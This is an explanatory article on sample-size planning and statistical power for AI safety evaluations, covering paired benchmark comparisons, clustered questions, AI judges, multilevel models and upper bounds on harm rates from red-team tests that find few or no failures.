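# Sample-Size Planning and Statistical Power in AI Safety and Evaluation Studies

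## Statistical power and how a sample is planned

AI safety evaluations test how often, or how well, a model does something its developer or a regulator wants to prevent, such as helping with a crime or deceiving its user. Evaluators use a limited number of prompts, tasks or human participants to infer how the model behaves in general. Sample-size planning means choosing that number before the test starts. The central quantity is statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real.

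Suppose a developer retrains a model to refuse harmful requests, then sends 100 such requests to the old version and another 100 to the new one. The old version gives 10 harmful answers and the new one gives 8, and a standard test finds no significant difference. The retraining may have done nothing, or it may have worked and 200 requests were too few to show it. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for researchers who run randomised field experiments, describes the worst outcome of an underpowered study as a null result that someone uses to shut down a programme that works. In AI safety, the corresponding mistake is to find no significant change in a small test and release a model that has become more harmful.

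### Errors, intervals and effects

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, here the assumption that both versions give harmful answers at the same rate. A false positive (type I error) is a finding of a difference where none exists. The significance level is the false-positive rate the tester accepts, usually 5%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. A result is significant when the p-value is below the significance level. A two-sided test can detect a difference in either direction.

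Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference. Failing to detect one is a false negative (type II error). The usual target is 80% power, which leaves a 20% chance of a false negative. With a 5% significance level, that is four times the chance of a false positive. J-PAL traces this greater tolerance for false negatives to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who thought false positives were the worse error. That tolerance is hard to defend for a safety test, where a false positive causes some delay but a false negative can put a dangerous model into use. Some planners choose 90% power, and the target is 95% in one proposal for trials with human participants.

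A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. It can also be read as the range of values that the data do not refute. In the example, the interval runs from a rise of about 6 percentage points in the rate of harmful answers to a fall of about 10. The result is "not significant" because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a fall of 5 points, which would halve the rate.

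The effect of concern is the smallest difference or harm rate that would change a safety decision. Researchers state it before anyone sees the data. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a given design detects with the chosen power, usually 80%. A test is large enough when its minimum detectable effect is no bigger than the effect of concern.

### The arithmetic for a fall from 10% to 5%

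Say the developer will adopt the retraining only if it cuts harmful answers from 10% to 5%. Chance alone moves any measured rate around, and the standard error measures by how much. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of the two models and each model answers n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

To reach significance at the two-sided 5% level, the observed difference must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all tests would fall short by bad luck. Another 0.84 standard errors of margin brings the success rate to 80%. The true effect must therefore be 2.8 standard errors, the figure that Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, also use. Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

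n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 10% and 5%, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 432 prompts per model. The same number also gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

The required sample size follows an inverse-square rule because the difference is squared in the denominator. An effect half as large needs a standard error half as large, which takes about four times as many prompts because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) state the rule for continuous outcomes in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, a guide for clinical trials. The rule is approximate for rates, because the variance p(1 − p) changes with the rate. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7.5% takes about 2,000 prompts per model, some 4.6 times as many as detecting a fall from 10% to 5%.

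The formula relates the significance level, the power, the two rates and the number of prompts, so a planner who fixes all but one of them can calculate the last. The table shows the results for several cases, all at the two-sided 5% level.

| Prompts per model | True fall in harmful answers | Power | Quantity solved for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 432 | 10% to 5% | 80% | Prompts |
| 578 | 10% to 5% | 90% | Prompts |
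| 2,000 | 10% to 7.5% | 80% | Prompts |
| 100 | 10% to 5% | 27% | Power |
| 432 | 10% to 7.5% | 26% | Power |
| 100 | 10% to about 1% | 80% | Minimum detectable effect |

So the 100-prompt test in the opening example would miss a real halving of harmful answers almost three times in four. It would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of retraining only if retraining removed nearly all the harmful answers.

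These figures assume that each prompt is an independent observation and that each model gets its own prompts. A paired comparison, which runs both models on the same prompts, usually needs fewer, while clusters of near-identical prompts increase the number needed. The approximation is also unreliable when failures are very rare or absent. When no formula fits, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation. The researcher generates thousands of artificial datasets in which the assumed effect is real, runs the planned test on each, and calculates the share in which the test finds the effect.

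### Why the effect of concern must come from the decision

The sample-size formula works with any assumed effect, and a planner short of money has a reason to enter a large one because it requires a smaller sample. Kenneth Schulz and David Grimes used the term "sample size samba" for the practice of adjusting the assumed effect until it justifies the sample researchers already have. Cook and colleagues instead call for a difference that matters to at least one stakeholder group, such as patients, clinicians, regulators or funders. *Sample Size and Power Calculations*, a guide to field experiments from Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), likewise recommends choosing the effect for its relevance to policy or cost-effectiveness, not for convenience. For an AI developer, the equivalent is a change in the harm rate that would lead it to delay or restrict a release.

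Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, explains why a small pilot test is the wrong source for the effect size, although it looks more objective. A pilot gives some indication of the effect a study may find, but the sample size should rest on the effect worth finding, which is a matter of judgement. Pilots are also imprecise. A 15% response rate among 40 participants has a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 29%. Researchers also tend to go ahead when a pilot looks promising, often because chance has inflated the effect, so the main study ends up too small. For example, if a lucky pilot showed a fall from 10% to 2.5%, the formula would give a sample of only 160 prompts per model. If the real fall were to 5%, that test would have about 40% power.

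A pilot study can supply the baseline rate. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of pilot trials, suggests 60 to 100 subjects in a single group for estimating an event rate. The planner should still try several baseline rates, because detecting a fall from 15% to 10% takes about 680 prompts per model, while detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes 432.

Gelman and Carlin also object to planning around the smallest important effect. The true effect may be smaller than anything the planner would call important, and the study will then be too small to find it. That is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to know whether an effect exists. It matters less for a release decision, since by definition an effect below the threshold would not have changed the decision. But the evaluator then needs to justify the threshold. If a model receives a million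 harmful requests, a rise of one percentage point in the rate of harmful answers means 10,000 more of them.

### Reading a non-significant result

When a test finds no significant effect, people usually ask whether it had enough power. Statistical software often reports observed power, which is power computed from the effect the study observed. In the opening example, the observed fall was 2 points, which gives an observed power of about 8%.

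Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, proved that observed power adds no information beyond the p-value. For a one-sided test based on the normal distribution, observed power is 1 − Φ(Z_α − Z_p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Z_α is the cut-off for significance and Z_p is the observed test statistic. Once the cut-off is fixed, observed power depends only on Z_p, which also determines the p-value. At a significance level of 0.05, a p-value of 0.05 gives observed power of 50% and a larger p-value gives less, so a non-significant result in such a test cannot have high observed power.

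Their second argument is that treating high power plus a null result as proof of no effect leads to a contradiction. Suppose two tests have the same number of prompts and the same observed fall, neither of them significant, but test A has less noise than test B. Test A is closer to significance, so it provides more evidence that something changed. But test A also has higher computed power, so by this reasoning it provides more evidence that nothing changed. The contradiction persists when the analyst computes power for some important effect instead of the observed one. In one of Hoenig and Heisey's examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The computed power to detect an effect of 4 is about 97%, yet the data do not rule out an effect of that size.

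Good planning doesn't guarantee a conclusive result. Suppose the developer had used 432 prompts per model, which gives 80% power to detect a 5-point fall, and again measured 10% and 8%. The confidence interval would run from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2, so a 5-point fall would remain possible. Power describes only what a design could have found, so readers need the confidence interval to see which effects the data exclude.

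A power calculation can still be legitimate when it is made after the data are collected. Gelman and Carlin recommend such calculations provided that the assumed effect comes from outside the study. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) also distinguishes them from observed power, and objects to trusting a calculation merely because it was made in advance. The 27% power of the 100-prompt test to detect a fall from 10% to 5% is legitimate in this sense because it does not depend on what the 200 answers contained.

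To show that a difference is negligible, evaluators need an equivalence test. They set bounds in advance, within which a difference would be too small to matter, and test whether the difference lies inside them. Unlike in a standard test, the null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the bound, and evaluators must reject it to conclude that the difference is negligible. In the procedure that Hoenig and Heisey take from Donald Schuirmann, the analyst computes a 90% confidence interval and declares equivalence if the whole interval lies inside the bounds. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

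The opening example fails to demonstrate equivalence within bounds of 5 points either way. Its 90% interval extends nearly 7 points on each side of the estimate and would not have fitted inside the bounds even if both models had given 10 harmful answers. If both true rates are 10%, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence takes about 620 prompts per model, well above the 432 needed to detect a 5-point difference. A developer that cares only whether the new model is worse can use a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test. Hoenig and Heisey argue for reversing the burden of proof in public health and regulation, where wrongly concluding that no difference exists is often the more serious error. The same reasoning applies to a claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one.

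### Why small studies exaggerate

Small samples distort positive findings too. With 100 prompts per model, an observed fall must reach about 7.3 points to be significant. If the true fall is 5 points, every significant estimate of a fall is therefore too large. Gelman and Carlin measure this with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. Here the ratio is about 1.9, so the significant estimates would average about 9.5 points. At 80% power the ratio is 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and below 10% a significant result also has a considerable chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

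Whether a sample is small depends on the size of the effect, as one of their cases shows. A survey of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research on births made a true difference above 1 point very implausible. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from that design would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the effect about eightfold.

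Card and colleagues give an example from AI evaluation in which 65% of all people prefer chat system B to system A. A comparison with 100 raters has over 80% power to detect this preference, while one with 25 raters has about 30%. With 25 raters, the result is significant only if at least 18 (72%) favour B, so any significant result in B's favour overstates its advantage. If a developer runs several small tests of a safety measure and publishes only the one significant result, that result will therefore tend to overstate the measure's effect.

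Statisticians disagree about how to express the problem. Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, prefer to report either the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would reach significance (7.3 points in the example), or an estimate corrected for selection. *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (Lakens, 2025) includes a reply from Andrew Gelman, who stands by his measures and tells students never to collect data before simulating the study. Both sides accept that selecting significant results from small studies inflates effect estimates.

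### Pre-registration

Readers have little reason to trust a stated effect of concern or equivalence bounds if the evaluator could have chosen them after seeing the results. The same is true of a sample size if the evaluator could have stopped testing as soon as a result looked good. Pre-registration prevents both problems by creating a dated public or escrowed record of the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before data collection.

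In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game in which unsafe development was faster but built up a risk of a setback. They pre-registered the hypothesis that a higher maximum risk would lead to safer choices, and reported no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. They also found that participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and labelled this analysis exploratory, so readers can tell it apart from the planned test. Pre-registration does not make the null result more precise. The two groups behaved almost identically on average (t = −0.01), but how large a difference the experiment can exclude depends on the width of the confidence interval.

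## Sample-size formulas for comparing models on a benchmark

The formula that gave 432 prompts per model assumes that each model answers a separate set of independent prompts, once each. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score many models, and comparisons on one rarely meet these conditions. Both models usually answer the same questions, they may answer each one several times, and the questions often come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out how each of these changes the required sample size.

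### Variation between questions and between answers

Miller treats a benchmark's n questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The evaluator wants the model's average score over that population. Miller splits the score on question i into two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the model would get if it answered question i over and over, and ε_i is the luck of one particular answer. A model that solves a question 70% of the time has x_i = 0.7, though any single answer scores 0 or 1. The variance of the model's average score on the benchmark is then

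[Var(x) + E(σ_i²)] / n

Var(x) is the variance between questions, which is large when some are much harder than others. E(σ_i²) is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, averaged over all questions. For right/wrong scores, the two add up to p(1 − p), the term in the earlier formula.

Adding questions shrinks both parts of the variance, while adding answers per question shrinks only the second. If the model answers each question K times and the evaluator averages the K scores, the second part becomes E(σ_i²)/K. Miller gives the example of a benchmark where the model's chance of solving a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(x) = 1/12 and E(σ_i²) = 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The evaluator must average the scores within each question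 before computing the standard error, because treating 10 answers to each of 198 questions as 1,980 independent observations would understate the error.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question in a single token (a word or part of a word), the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct token as the score. This removes the random variation that comes from sampling an answer. The method doesn't work for models that reason before they answer.

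Miller advises against a similar fix, which is to set the model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to zero. In his example, the model would then be always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half, which would triple Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4. Changing the temperature also alters the behaviour being tested, so a harmful answer that the model gives one time in five at its normal temperature might never appear at zero.

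### The formula for a paired comparison

When models A and B answer the same n questions, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other on each question and analyse the differences. This paired comparison reduces the variance of the estimated mean difference by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n. The covariance is usually positive because models tend to do poorly on the same questions, so Miller calls the reduction "free".

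His sample-size formula is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of independent questions |
| α | Significance level, usually 5%, which makes z_{α/2} = 1.96 |
| β | Chance of a false negative, usually 20%, which makes z_β = 0.84 |
| δ | Minimum detectable effect: the true difference in average score |
| ω² | Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B), the variance between questions of the true difference between the models |
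| σ_A², σ_B² | Average variance between repeated answers, for each model |
| K_A, K_B | Number of answers per question, for each model |

The derivation follows the same steps as for the 432-prompt formula, but uses the standard error of the average difference, SE = √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n]. The true difference must again be z_{α/2} + z_β standard errors from zero (2.8 at the usual settings), so δ = (z_{α/2} + z_β) × SE. Substituting for SE, squaring and solving for n gives the formula.

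In his first example, Miller calculates how many questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power. The scores are token probabilities, so σ_A² and σ_B² are zero, and he sets ω² at 1/9. This gives n = 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

Miller's value of 1/9 for ω² doesn't match the assumptions behind it, which are that the two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions give ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which lowers the required number of questions to 727. A correlation of one third would give 1/9, and with no correlation the test would need about 1,450 questions. The formula is still valid, but a planner should take the correlation from real data. The advice to write 1,000 questions also depends on the 3-point target. Detecting a 1-point effect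 would take about 8,700 questions with ω² = 1/9.

The second example fixes the benchmark at 198 questions and solves for δ. Miller keeps ω² = 1/9 and sets σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6. With one answer per question the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points. With 10 answers per question from each model it falls to 7.5 points. (With ω² = 1/12 the figures would be 12.9 and 6.8.)

That is a large gain, but even infinitely many repeated answers would leave the minimum detectable effect in this example at about 6.6 points, because they don't reduce ω². If the evaluator instead collected the same 1,980 answers per model from 1,980 different questions, the minimum detectable effect would be 4.2 points. Repeats make sense when questions are scarce and answers are easy to generate, which is common where experts have to write the questions.

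### Clustered questions and the design effect

These formulas assume that questions are independent. Reading-comprehension benchmarks such as DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats the same maths problems in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong, so the later questions add less information than the first.

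Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, and applies them to results from Anthropic models. The evaluator adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of questions in the same cluster, which is positive when their scores tend to rise and fall together. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, and it equals the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry the same information.

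| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is more than three times the naive one, so nearly 10,000 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, clustering reduces the effective sample size only slightly. Planners therefore can't infer the design effect from a benchmark's layout and have to estimate it from earlier results.

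If all clusters have m questions, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. MGSM has 10 versions of each problem, and its r is about 0.28. Test prompts for harmful behaviour can have the same structure, since evaluators often reword one request many times. Suppose an evaluator writes 10 wordings of each harmful request, and r is again 0.28. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would then take about 1,520 prompts per model (152 requests), compared with 432 if the prompts were unrelated.

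For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the score differences, and it may be weaker than the correlation between the scores. Miller's adjusted formula replaces ω², σ_A² and σ_B² with clustered versions. He recommends estimating these from data in which the models answered each question many times, and sampling whole clusters if the evaluator uses only part of the benchmark.

### A bound for paired right/wrong scores

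Miller's formula needs three variances, and a planner may have no data to estimate them from. For right/wrong scores with one answer per question, a single number can replace all three. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, use this number to plan tests of quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. They compare 16-bit models with their 4-bit versions, but the same mathematics applies to comparing a model before and after safety training.

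On each item, the difference between the two versions' scores is −1, 0 or +1. The disagreement rate ρ_d is the share of items on which exactly one version is right. The variance of the difference is exactly ρ_d − δ², which can't exceed ρ_d. Putting ρ_d in its place gives an upper bound on the minimum detectable effect for m items:

δ* ≤ (z_{α/2} + z_β) × √(ρ_d / m)

At 10% disagreement, 5% significance and 80% power, the bound is 8.9 points for 100 items and 4.0 points for 500. If the two versions disagree on only 5% of items, the bound for 500 items falls to 2.8 points. Zhuang and colleagues say this restates a method that Olli Miettinen published in 1968.

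The exact variance also shows how much pairing could reduce the required sample in the retraining example, where harmful answers fall from 10% to 5%. If the two versions failed independently, they would disagree on 14% of prompts, and the required sample would again be 432. If they disagreed on only 7%, with 6% of prompts going from harmful to safe and 1% from safe to harmful, about 212 shared prompts would be enough.

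The bound assumes three things: the items are independent, the models always give the same answer to the same prompt, and the planner has a defensible upper limit for the disagreement rate ρ_d. The second assumption fails for most models in normal use, because they sample their answers and can respond differently to the same prompt. In Miller's illustration of evenly spread difficulty, two runs of the same model would disagree on a third of the questions. The formula still works if the planner enters this higher rate, which gives a bound of 7.2 points for 500 items.

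Zhuang and colleagues turn the bound into a five-line pre-registration template:

1. State what the test will estimate and on how many items, including whether the figure refers to one subsample or to several combined.
2. State the significance level and the power.
3. State an upper limit for the disagreement rate and justify it.
4. State the minimum detectable effect that follows.
5. Commit to keeping the result of every item and reporting how often each version alone was right. If the upper 95% confidence bound on the observed disagreement rate exceeds the limit in line 3, recompute the minimum detectable effect.

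The fifth line makes the planning assumption checkable. It also means a planner who expects 10% disagreement should register a higher limit, because if the versions disagree on exactly 10% of 500 items, the upper bound is about 13%. At that bound, the minimum detectable effect rises from 4.0 to 4.5 points.

They could not make this check in their own pilot. They ran four models on four benchmarks, with 500 items per combination, but saved only the totals, citing their computing budget. Without item-level results they could not count disagreements, so 10% remained an assumption. All 16 differences were smaller than 4.0 points. The largest, a 3.2-point drop for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, is below the minimum detectable effect at 10% disagreement and above it at 5%.

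Zhuang and colleagues recommend describing effects below the minimum detectable effect as "not power-distinguishable at this sample size" instead of "small". They are right to avoid "small", but an observed difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so it does not have to reach the minimum detectable effect of 2.8 standard errors. The 3.2-point drop would have been significant in a paired test at any disagreement rate below about 13%, although one such result in 16 comparisons could easily be chance. Once the data are in, the evaluator needs the confidence interval, but the data needed to compute a paired one were discarded in the pilot.

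Prompt layout was another source of variation in the pilot, and adding items does not remove it. Changing the layout moved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 2 to 10 points. Much of that is noise, because each layout was tested on only 50 items, but it is as large as the effects the pilot was meant to detect. Anyone comparing two versions of a model should choose one prompt first and use it for both.

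### Where the normal approximation fails

The formulas so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normal. To test how many scores that takes, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, simulated 80,000 benchmark results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, for models whose true accuracy they knew. They then counted how often each type of confidence interval contained that accuracy.

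With few items, intervals from the normal approximation were too narrow and contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. So did bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed scores thousands of times. The failure is easiest to see when a model gets every item right or every item wrong, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. This matters most for rare harmful behaviour. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, remained reliable with few items, as did Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior assumption about the accuracy.

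Clustering and pairing make the problem worse. Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks, and in the paired simulations only the Bayesian methods came close to the correct coverage at small sizes. Using the normal formulas at these sizes gives a false-positive rate above the stated 5% and makes the stated power unreliable.

Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They consider it unreliable below "a few hundred", so it is safe for Miller's 969-question example but doubtful for his 198-question one. Many benchmarks that matter for advanced models are that small because they are expensive to make. CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labeled by law students and attorneys, cost an estimated $2 million.

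Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, covers samples of 15 to 100 items and implements the recommendations in a software tool called evalstats. His simulations support the case against the bootstrap, since no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage on paired right/wrong data, even at 100 items. They also support the Wilson interval for a single model. But for comparing two models on the same items, he found that the Bonett–Price interval, a small adjustment to the normal one, beats Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method on worst-case coverage and false positives. The best choice depends partly on which scenarios each team simulated, but both methods are easy to use and better than the plain normal interval.

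A small test gives a wide interval even when the interval is computed correctly. At 10% disagreement, the paired bound for 50 items is 12.5 points, and choosing a better interval doesn't change it much. With better methods, an evaluator can avoid claiming more than the data support, but still needs more items or less noise to detect a smaller effect.

### When an AI model does the scoring

Evaluators often use a second AI model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is correct or harmful. This makes it cheap to score thousands of answers, but the formulas above give the right power only if the scores are right on average. Judges have systematic biases, for instance towards longer or more confident answers. If one model writes longer answers than the other, the judge can create a difference between them where none exists. More items then make the false difference look more certain, because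 they shrink the standard error but not the bias.

Arawjo finds that high agreement between the judge and human raters on a sample, a common defence of using a judge, doesn't protect against false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives peaked when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers call "almost perfect", and returned to normal only above 0.99. For right/wrong scores, better agreement reduced false positives but did not eliminate them.

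Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced. People score a random subset of the items. The evaluator uses their scores to estimate the judge's average error, then corrects the judge's scores on the full set. In Arawjo's simulations, the corrected tests kept false positives near 5%, provided the human-scored items were a random sample.

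The correction changes the sample-size calculation, because the human labels now limit the precision. If people score h of N items, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and theirs, the test has about as much power as one with

h / [1 − ρ²(1 − h/N)]

human labels and no judge. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 items, people score 100 of them, and ρ² is 0.4, the lowest value at which Arawjo thinks a judge is worth the trouble. The effective number of labels is then 156. An evaluator who enters 1,000 in a power formula will badly overstate what the test can detect.

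### What multilevel models add

Clustered standard errors handle one kind of grouping at a time, but evaluation data often have several. Repeated answers are grouped by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader domain. A multilevel model estimates the variation at all these levels together. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a simple multilevel model with the safety benchmarks BBQ and SafetyBench, giving each prompt its own baseline because the same prompts recur under different search settings and in repeated runs.

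In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend Bayesian multilevel models for evaluations that may have fewer than 20 data points each. These models use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, most strongly where data are scarce. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all items would be about 78%, mostly because there are more reasoning items. The multilevel estimate is about 66%, midway between the two domains.

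Partial pooling gains precision by assuming that the groups resemble one another, which is risky in a safety test. If a model is harmless in nine areas and dangerous in a tenth that has only a few prompts, pooling will pull the estimate for the tenth towards those for the other nine. An evaluator worried about a particular area should plan enough prompts to test it separately.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose comparing the two models' intervals to judge whether the models differ or are equivalent. If the intervals don't overlap, the models differ, and if one lies entirely inside the other, the models are equivalent. Both rules have problems. When two independent estimates are equally precise, their intervals stop overlapping only once the difference reaches about 2.8 times its standard error, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. A test planned for 80% power would therefore have only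 about 50% under the first rule.

The equivalence rule is worse, because it doesn't set in advance how large a difference still counts as equivalent, and a noisy study can easily satisfy it. Suppose one model gives 5 harmful answers to 50 prompts and another gives 100 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. The 95% intervals run from about 4% to 21% and from about 8% to 12%. The second interval lies inside the first, so the models count as equivalent under the rule, even though the first model's harm rate could be twice the second's.

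*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, is more useful for planning. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. Miller's framework concerns generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no error, so Var(x) drops out and only the variation between repeated answers remains.

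On 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty, with one answer per question, the standard error is 2.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.6 points for generalized accuracy. With 10 answers per question, the errors fall to 0.9 and 2.2 points. According to NIST's summary of the report, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that a model is safe almost always concerns requests outside the test, so its sample size should be based on the standard error for generalized accuracy. Even then, the claim extends only to requests like those in the benchmark.

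Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks and found that multilevel models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals. Multilevel models require more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. They also separate the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. Two tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one on reading tables and one on spotting logical fallacies, had average scores of about 83%. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their scores varied more between table questions. Adding questions would therefore improve precision relatively more on the table task, and adding answers per question would improve it relatively more on the fallacy task. Miller's formula also requires these variances as inputs.

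### What more questions cannot fix

An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied a multilevel analysis to 22 agent benchmarks to see what limits the ranking of models. They measure reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects lasting differences between models. For t tasks and s scaffolds it is

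σ_M² / [σ_M² + σ_MT²/t + σ_MS²/s + σ_e²/(ts)]

σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MT² reflects models doing better on particular tasks, σ_MS² reflects models doing better with particular scaffolds, and σ_e² is the remaining noise. As t grows, two of the error terms vanish but σ_MS²/s does not. With the scaffolds in their data, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

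Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were much more reliable (0.935 to 0.994) than rankings of models alone (0.148 to 0.841). A developer that will release one system can therefore learn a lot from testing that system. If users can put the model into other scaffolds, the developer needs to test several, and adding tasks is a poor substitute. These estimates are uncertain because most of the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues examined most closely had only two scaffolds. They project that spreading a fixed number of tasks across all nine benchmarks, instead of using just one, would raise the reliability of an overall ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

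### Finding power by simulation

No simple formula covers a paired test with clustered prompts, few items and an imperfect judge. The planner can instead simulate the whole study, the approach that Card and colleagues recommend. Bowyer and colleagues' methods for generating artificial benchmark data provide most of what is needed. For two models on the same items, the steps are:

1. Choose the true rates, for instance 10% and 5% harmful answers, and a correlation between the models.
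2. For each item, draw two random numbers from normal distributions with that correlation. Set the averages of the distributions so that the first number is positive 10% of the time and the second 5% of the time, and count a positive number as a harmful answer.
3. Run the planned test on a few thousand such datasets, and change the number of items until 80% of them give a significant result.

To add clusters, the planner draws each cluster's harm rate from a beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1. If the overall rate is θ, the distribution's parameters are dθ and d(1 − θ), and the correlation within clusters is 1/(d + 1). Setting d to about 2.6 gives the correlation of 0.28 from MGSM.

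With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, which is accurate enough for planning. The inputs are a larger source of uncertainty, so the planner should try several values for the correlations and budget for the less favourable ones. The planner should also run the simulation with equal harm rates for both models. If clearly more than 5% of those runs are significant, the test produces too many false positives, and the planner should replace it rather than rely on its estimated power.

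## What a red-team test with few or no failures can show

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden behaviour. Testers often find very few failures, and sometimes none. A developer may then want to claim that the model's harm rate is low, or that it is lower than the previous model's. Supporting the second claim usually takes many times more prompts than supporting the first.

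### How high the harm rate could still be

If each of n independent prompts has a probability p of drawing a harmful answer, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n. The table gives this chance for several test sizes. The figures appear in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint from the security company APIsec, and they match the formula.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
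|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. More often than not, a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would have no failures on a test of that size.

To get an upper bound on the harm rate, the evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

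p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts, this bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends the exact version because it works at any confidence level. For instance, replacing 0.05 with 0.025 gives 0.71%, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.

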